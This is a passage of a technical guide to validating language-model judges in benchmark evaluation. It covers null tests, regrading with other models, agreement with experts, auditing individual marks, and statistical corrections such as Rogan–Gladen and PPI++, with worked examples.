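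The researchers used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public test of whether judges can recognise better responses. They also paired an answer the benchmark labels better with one it labels worse. The judges could call a tie and received either neutral or stricter instructions. The table shows three of the four judges.

| Judge | Instructions | False preferences in 102 identical pairs | Chose the better answer |
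|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 86.8% |

With strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B passed the null test but often failed to pick the better answer. It declared a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons, compared with one under neutral instructions. Even a judge that always declared a tie would pass the null test, and an extractor that always returned NONE would pass every test with null traces, so null tests need to include some responses that deserve credit.

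Neutral gpt-oss had the reverse result. It recognised better answers well, but it had two false preferences in 102 pairs, which put the upper limit on its true rate at 6.0%, above the 5% that Usami and colleagues allowed. The true rate may still be 5% or lower, but 102 pairs were too few to show this. The same model had no false preferences in a separate test with 96 pairs of identical programs, so a pass on one kind of task is weak evidence that a model will be reliable on another.

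A grader can also do well overall but badly on one type of question. In a larger test with 485 other tasks, Qwen3.5-35B with strict instructions chose the better answer in 79.7% of comparisons. On tasks about following precise instructions, it did so in only 37.7%.

Empty responses need their own test. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of answers that were empty or contained only spaces. Those 80 pairs came from two prompts, each repeated 40 times, so the result may not generalise. It is still a good reason to record empty responses as unanswered before they reach a grader.

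### Replacing the grading model

Evaluators can measure how much a score depends on the grader by having several models grade the same responses. Yan and colleagues did this with six open-weight models, using each as a projector and as a judge with the reference answer. For each subject model, they subtracted the lowest score any grader gave it from the highest. The table shows the range of these differences across the six subject models, in percentage points.

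| Benchmark | With different projectors | With different judges |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 to 7.6 | 8.2 to 31.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.0 to 10.1 | 11.6 to 23.7 |
| GPQA Main | 2.2 to 5.8 | 9.6 to 27.0 |

Projectors also agreed with each other more closely than judges did in a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and two versions of DeepSeek V3.1. Changing the projector moved a score by 1.0 to 3.5 points, compared with 5.6 to 10.6 points for changing the judge.

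How much the choice of projector affects a comparison depends on whether it moves every subject model's score by the same amount. On ARC-Challenge, the differences between projectors were nearly the same for all six subject models. One projector that reads poorly could produce this pattern by lowering every score about equally, which would barely affect the ranking. On GPQA Diamond, changing the projector moved one model's score by 2.0 points and another's by 10.1, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

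Close agreement between graders doesn't rule out leakage. If two graders each solve Angela's problem themselves, both will return 38. Strong graders are especially likely to agree this way because they more often reach the one correct answer. Replacing a grader is therefore most informative when the new one is much weaker. If only the strong grader finds correct answers in unfinished responses, someone should read those responses to check whether the answers are there.

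Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026) note that models often share training data, stylistic preferences and safety policies. They call it "correlation collapse" when a panel of judges looks confident only because its members share a bias. Across five benchmarks, the majority vote of such panels was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

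On MMLU items, the majority of 17 judges chose the wrong one of two answers 23.0% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge would have to be wrong on about 41% of the items to produce that figure, which is only slightly better than chance. It is much more likely that many judges got the same items wrong. Adding more judges of the same kind would do little to fix this.

Disagreement between judges can still help evaluators decide which items need human review. Ba and colleagues computed a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement with one another and, where available, their sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. On the half of MMLU items with the lowest risk scores, the judges' majority verdict was wrong only 6.2% of the time.

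Swapping graders can also show whether a grader is lenient towards its own model's responses, if every grader marks the same ones. Otherwise, a grader may look lenient because its own model's answers are better or easier to mark. Selvam and Ghosh compared their three judges answer by answer. The judge that had written an answer caught planted errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often. Any leniency towards planted errors in its own answers was therefore small on average.

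### Comparing the grader with experts

The share of verdicts on which a grader and an expert agree can be misleading. If a weak subject model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the expert on 90. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance if both graders kept their overall acceptance rates but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that rejects everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

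Kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too generous or too strict. Suppose an expert accepts 20 of 100 responses, and the grader accepts those 20 and eight more. They agree on 92%, and

*p*ₑ = 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.632,

so kappa is 0.78. If the expert accepts 28 responses and the grader accepts only 20 of them, kappa is also 0.78. The first grader raises the score from 20% to 28%, while the second lowers it from 28% to 20%. Evaluators who are worried about inflation therefore need to report sensitivity and specificity too.

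Experts also disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say how much agreement is enough. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the model with the human graders it might replace:

1. Set aside one human grader. For each response that person marked, check whether the person's mark or the model's is closer to the other humans' marks.
2. Test whether the model is closer nearly as often as the person is. The evaluator decides in advance how large a shortfall to allow, since a model is cheaper than a person.
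3. Repeat this for every human grader. The winning rate is the share of people against whom the model succeeds, and a rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

If one expert's marks serve as the reference, the test measures the distance from those marks instead.

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used this test on exam-style cases in German law. They collected 45 solutions to 15 cases, with one solution per case from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution blind, and the case's author provided the expert reference.

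By most ordinary measures, GPT-5.4-mini did well as a judge. Its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the blind reviewers' at a kappa of 0.60, and its marks out of 100 correlated with their average at 0.76. Its typical error was 10.8 points, while the three reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. Its average mark was almost identical to theirs, so it was neither generous nor strict overall.

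The alternative annotator test was less reassuring. Against the expert reference, GPT-5.4-mini had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions, which is a pass, and 0.00 on model-written ones, which is a fail. The other five judges also had lower winning rates on model-written solutions. An evaluator who had validated GPT-5.4-mini only on human-written solutions would have approved it to grade model-written ones, despite its failure on them.

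The sample is small, however. Each of the 15 model-written solutions had three reviews, so the five reviewers marked nine each on average, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. A judge that is good enough can fail on a sample this small. With only five reviewers, the winning rate can also change only in steps of 0.2, and Nagl and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for this judge. The lower correlation with reviewers on model-written solutions, 0.64, still suggests a real difference. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* showed the opposite pattern, so evaluators can't assume that the difference is always in the same direction.

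### Auditing individual marks

Overall agreement with experts may hardly change if only a few responses receive undeserved credit, so an audit looks for those responses directly. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited the scores of 42 models on tasks that often required using tools or producing files. A language model judged all or part of the work in 4,096 runs. Fixed rules flagged 182 positive scores with little evidence behind them, such as those for runs that had produced no file. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the full record of each flagged run and found 143 of the scores unsupported.

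| What happened | Models run locally | Models used through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The subject model repeated itself until it ran out of space | 86 | 0 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer for the subject model's answer | 12 | 14 |
| The subject model wrote something that looked like a tool command but ran nothing | 20 | 0 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 5 | 2 |
| The subject model ran out of time | 1 | 3 |
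| Total | 124 | 19 |

In one case, the task was to find unusual values in a table, and the reference answer named two. The subject model replied that there were none. The judge reported that the subject model had identified both, and gave it credit. The judge took the values from the reference rather than finding them itself, but this inflated the score in the same way.

The 12 local models were generally the weaker ones, and they received 124 of the 143 unsupported scores. Keeping these scores would have made the local models look closer to the stronger models.

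The researchers set the unsupported scores to zero and compared the results with experts' scores for 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error fell from 0.098 to 0.049. The remaining error isn't surprising, because the audit could only lower scores and checked only those the rules had flagged. It could easily have missed cases where the judge gave credit for a complete but wrong solution, so 143 is probably an undercount.

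When a grader disagrees with a label, the grader isn't always wrong. Selvam and Ghosh labelled answers by whether they repeated a planted false claim, but asked the graders to flag any factual error. The graders flagged some answers that avoided the planted claim, and these counted as false alarms. One person reviewed 25 of these cases and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 the grader had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

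In one case, the judge correctly objected to an answer that avoided the false claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with a change to lease accounting that another body had made. None of the 25 cases was a genuine false alarm, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 12%, and the cases were not a simple random sample. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the labels would have blamed the judges for many correct verdicts.

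### A test protocol

Evaluators should test the grading step on at least one weak and one strong subject model and keep the results separate. A strong model makes few errors, so its responses give little evidence of how often the grader accepts wrong answers. If a subject model is 90% accurate, 100 responses contain about 10 wrong answers. Even if the grader rejects all 10, it could still accept up to 26% of wrong answers, at 95% confidence. If the subject model is 30% accurate, 100 responses contain about 70 wrong answers, and rejecting them all would lower that limit to about 4%.

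The cheaper tests should come first, so that evaluators can fix obvious problems before they pay experts.

1. Decide what deserves credit, including implied answers, skipped steps and responses that give several answers. Give the grader and the experts the same rules.
2. Fix the grading model, its prompt and settings, and the code that reads its verdicts, then grade a sample twice. Usami and colleagues treat a change to any of these parts as a new judge. Count unreadable verdicts too. One of their judges wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the code could not accept.
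3. Run null inputs, with empty responses as a separate group. About 60 inputs with no failures put the true failure rate below 5%, and about 300 put it below 1%, both at 95% confidence.
4. Collect wrong responses from each subject model and write a corrected version of each. The grader should reject the first and accept the second. Run the grader alone on the same questions too. If it sees a reference answer, replace some references with wrong ones.
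5. Regrade the responses with a weaker model and with one from another developer. Read the responses on which the verdicts differ.
6. Have two experts mark a random sample from each subject model without seeing the grader's verdicts. Measure how well the experts agree with each other, then calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each subject model.
7. For a sample of accepted responses, ask a reviewer to point to the words that earn the credit. If there are none, the grader or the reference answer probably supplied the missing part. Review the rejected responses that experts would accept as well, and check the label before counting an error.

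If evaluators change the grader's prompt because of the test results, they should repeat the tests on new responses. They revised the prompt using the old responses, so retesting on those would make the grader look better than it is.

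## Correcting a score for known grading errors

Evaluators who have checked a sample of a judge's verdicts against human marks can estimate what the score would have been without the judge's errors. The standard formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges.

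### Deriving the formula

Let *s* be the subject model's true accuracy, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge accepts a share Se of the correct responses and a share 1 − Sp of the incorrect ones, so

observed score = *s* × Se + (1 − *s*)(1 − Sp) = *s* (Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp.

Solving for *s* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*s* = (observed score + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

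The denominator is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. At 0 the formula is undefined, because the verdicts contain no information about which responses are correct.

The first equation also shows when a raw score is too high. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses cancel out when a model's true accuracy is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). The judge inflates the scores of models below that accuracy and lowers the scores of models above it. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates every model less than 75% accurate.

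### A judge that lowers the score

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o judged each response by comparing it with the official answer. To check GPT-4o's judging, two of the researchers marked its own responses to the questions.

| | Correct according to people | Incorrect according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
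| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.850, and the specificity is 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968. The corrected score is

(0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 72%.

The judge lowered the score by 9.9 points, even though it was marking its own model's responses. Chae and colleagues found that it rejected some answers that were correct but less specific than the official one. It also tended to penalise extra detail when the official answer was short. With these error rates, the judge would underrate any model that is more than about 18% accurate.

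The formula is guaranteed to recover 72% here because the score and the error rates come from the same responses, so this result doesn't show that the correction works. The formula is useful for correcting other scores. In the study's main results, the judge accepted 59.0% of GPT-4o's responses when the model had the right regulations and 44.0% when a search system chose the documents. The corrected scores are 68.2% and 49.9%. The gap grows from 15.0 to 18.3 points because correcting two scores with the same error rates divides the gap between them by Youden's index.

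### When leakage changes the error rates

The study also gives the judge's scores for several smaller models, but people checked only GPT-4o's responses. To correct the smaller models' scores with the error rates measured on GPT-4o, an evaluator has to assume that the judge marks correct responses wrong, and incorrect responses right, at the same rates for every model. Lee and colleagues state this assumption. Their simulations show that the correction still works if the marked sample has a different share of correct responses from the test set, as long as the two error rates are the same in both.

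Leakage breaks that assumption because it lowers a grader's specificity more for subject models that leave more gaps to fill. Suppose a grader substitutes its own answer for 4% of a strong model's wrong responses and 19% of a weak model's, and 80% of those substitutes are right. Its specificity is then about 0.97 for the strong model and 0.85 for the weak one.

In an invented example, a weak subject model is truly right 30% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for it are both 0.85. The observed score is

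0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 36%.

An evaluator who corrects this score with the specificity of 0.968 measured on GPT-4o gets

(0.36 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.328 / 0.818 = 40%.

The corrected score is 10 points too high, compared with 6 for the raw score. At a specificity of 0.968, the judge would have wrongly accepted only about 2% of all responses, but it wrongly accepted 10.5%. The formula counts most of those as correct and then adds credit for correct responses that the judge rejected. With the right specificity, it gives 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%.

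The borrowed error rates still improve the comparison with GPT-4o in this example. The shared correction widens the raw gap from 26 points to 32, which is closer to the true gap of 42. But a shared correction can't fix a wrong ranking, because dividing a gap by a positive number never changes its sign.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge was worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones for one model than for another. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

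| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction more than doubled the gap in a ranking that was already wrong. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Leakage may not be the cause, because it should usually affect the weaker model more, and the judge's specificity was especially low for Gemma, the more accurate model.

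Evaluators should therefore measure error rates separately for each subject model. If that is too expensive, they could group models of similar ability, but should first check that the rates are similar within each group. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in Youden's index between two models, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

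### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

A corrected score is less certain than a raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge marks *n* responses, and people mark a separate sample containing *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect ones. Writing *o* for the observed score, Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error of the corrected score as

√[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *s*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1).

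The first term under the root is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity. Dividing by Youden's index magnifies all three. For small samples, Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one success and one failure to each error-rate estimate.

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of the weak model's responses, and people mark another 200, of which 60 are correct and 140 incorrect. The raw score of 36% has a 95% interval of 3.0 points either way, which excludes the true value of 30%. The corrected score has an interval of 8.2 points either way. Unlimited judge verdicts would narrow that only to 7.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human marks.

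Using only the 200 human marks would give a narrower interval of 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan–Gladen correction can give a narrower interval than human marks alone only when both are above about 85.4%, and even then only for some values of the true accuracy. Below that level, an evaluator who has a random sample of human-marked responses from the subject model would do better to report the human result or use a different correction.

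### Combining human marks with judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the marked sample to measure how far the judge's score is off on average, then subtracts that error from the judge's score on the unmarked responses. In the example, people accept 60 of the 200 marked responses, while the judge accepts 72, of which 51 are correct and 21 are incorrect. The judge's score is 6 percentage points too high, so its 36% score on the unmarked responses is corrected to 30%.

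A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human score and adjusts it only partly for the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human score + *w* × (judge's score on unmarked responses − judge's score on marked responses).

Setting the weight *w* to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Evaluators choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.53 here. If the judge is nearly useless, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human marks, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes extremely unstable.

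The table compares the methods for the weak model, using their published variance formulas.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval, in points either way |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 36% | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with this model's error rates | 30% | 8.2 |
| The 200 human marks alone | 30% | 6.4 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 30% | 6.1 |
| PPI++ | 30% | 5.0 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ reaches the best possible precision for right-or-wrong verdicts. They also tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating a random 10% of the votes as the marked sample. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide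 with the Rogan–Gladen correction, covering most of the scale, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

Prediction-powered inference can correct for leakage because it doesn't depend on why the judge makes mistakes, but the marked responses must be a random sample from the same subject model. In the fire-safety study, the judge scored GPT-4o's responses 9.9 points too low on average. If an evaluator instead used that error to correct the weak model's score, the basic method would raise it from 36% to about 46%. Fiedler shows that PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem, because if evaluators use marks from another model and choose the weight that would remove the bias, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

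Even with human marks on outputs from the right models, a single marked sample can mislead. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. The estimate with a second judge was similar. PPI++ relies mostly on the human marks when a judge is poor, so an unrepresentative marked sample could explain both estimates.

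### Putting bounds on the judge's error

With very few human marks, evaluators may prefer a method that accepts a small bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues propose one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). It uses maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable, to estimate the subject model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while keeping the error rates within set bounds.

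Shen and colleagues use the marked sample to set bounds for each rate. The bounds are a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability if all values were equally likely beforehand. In the example above, the judge accepted 51 of 60 correct responses, so its sensitivity would have to be between about 0.78 and 0.89. It rejected 119 of 140 incorrect ones, so its specificity would have to be between about 0.81 and 0.88. Marking more responses would narrow these ranges.

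In one test, Llama-3.3-70B judged whether responses from the much weaker Alpaca-7B were unsafe. The bounds reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence, with separate bounds for each group, reduced it by more than 30% when marks were scarce. These figures are for squared errors, so the typical error fell by only about 5% and 16%.

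Grouping could also help with leakage if evaluators separated responses that state a final answer from those that don't. Each group would need enough human marks of its own.

Shen and colleagues' theory covers the simpler case in which evaluators fix the error rates at exact values. If those values are wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluators collect. Bounds taken from a stronger subject model could cause a similar bias. With specificity fixed near 0.968, the weak model's score would stay too high, and thousands of extra judge verdicts would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

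### How much human marking a judge can save

All these methods still need human marks, and a judge can replace only a limited number of them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no better at judging than the subject model is at the task, its verdicts can at most double the value of the human marks. With 200 human marks, an evaluator can't do better than with 400 and no judge, however many responses the judge assesses.

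More precisely, let *b* be the subject model's true score and *a* the share of responses on which the judge's verdict is right. The theorem applies when 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*. It also assumes that marks and verdicts are right-or-wrong, that evaluators choose the marked responses at random, and that the method is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues first show that the judge can multiply the value of the marks by at most

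1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half under these conditions.

A grader can have high agreement but a weak correlation, as the earlier example of a grader that rejects everything showed. For a subject model that is right 90% of the time, even the most informative judge with 90% agreement would make an estimate from 100 marks only as precise as one from 180 marks without the judge.

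The twofold limit doesn't apply to a judge that is clearly better than the subject model. For that case, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge making at least *ε* times as many errors as the subject model can multiply the value of the marks by at most 2/*ε*. If the judge makes a quarter as many errors, the limit is a factor of eight. The actual gain can be much smaller. In the weak-model example above, the judge is right 85% of the time and the model only 30%, but the correlation formula limits the gain to a factor of 1.8.

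Experiments on MMLU found similarly modest gains. Each judge solved every question itself and used its own answers as the answer key. The possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it stayed below that even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B.

A judge with a reliable reference answer can reduce the number of human marks needed by far more. Luong and colleagues' short-answer grader could make each human mark as informative as about 20 marks used alone, judging by its agreement with experts on responses from two strong models. The reduction would be smaller if leakage made the grader less accurate on a weaker model, and the evaluator would need human marks on that model's responses to find out.

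### Reporting a corrected score

Reporting only how often the judge agrees with human markers is not enough. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right on a share *a* of responses can shift a model's score by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. The judge in the fire-safety study was right 88.3% of the time, so it could shift each model's score by up to 11.7 points. In the worst case, two models would have to score more than 23 points apart for their order to be certain.

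Fiedler advises evaluators to report whether a score is raw or corrected, which correction method they used, and whether the human-marked answers came from the same subject model. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index with confidence intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty the score's interval includes. When comparing two models, they should resample both models' results on the same questions together. If the judge's error rates are poor or differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

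The human marks can also be uncertain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that marking criteria often allow more than one reasonable interpretation. If one expert gives credit for "In four years Angela will be 42" and another doesn't, the judge's specificity depends on which expert's mark the evaluator treats as correct. Reports should therefore state the marking rules and how often the human markers disagreed.

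For the invented weak model, a report could read: "The judge accepted 36% of 1,000 responses. In a random sample of another 200 responses from the same model, it accepted 51 of 60 correct responses and 21 of 140 incorrect ones. The accuracy corrected with PPI++ is 30%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 35%. The interval accounts for sampling error in the responses and the human marks, but not for disagreement between markers."
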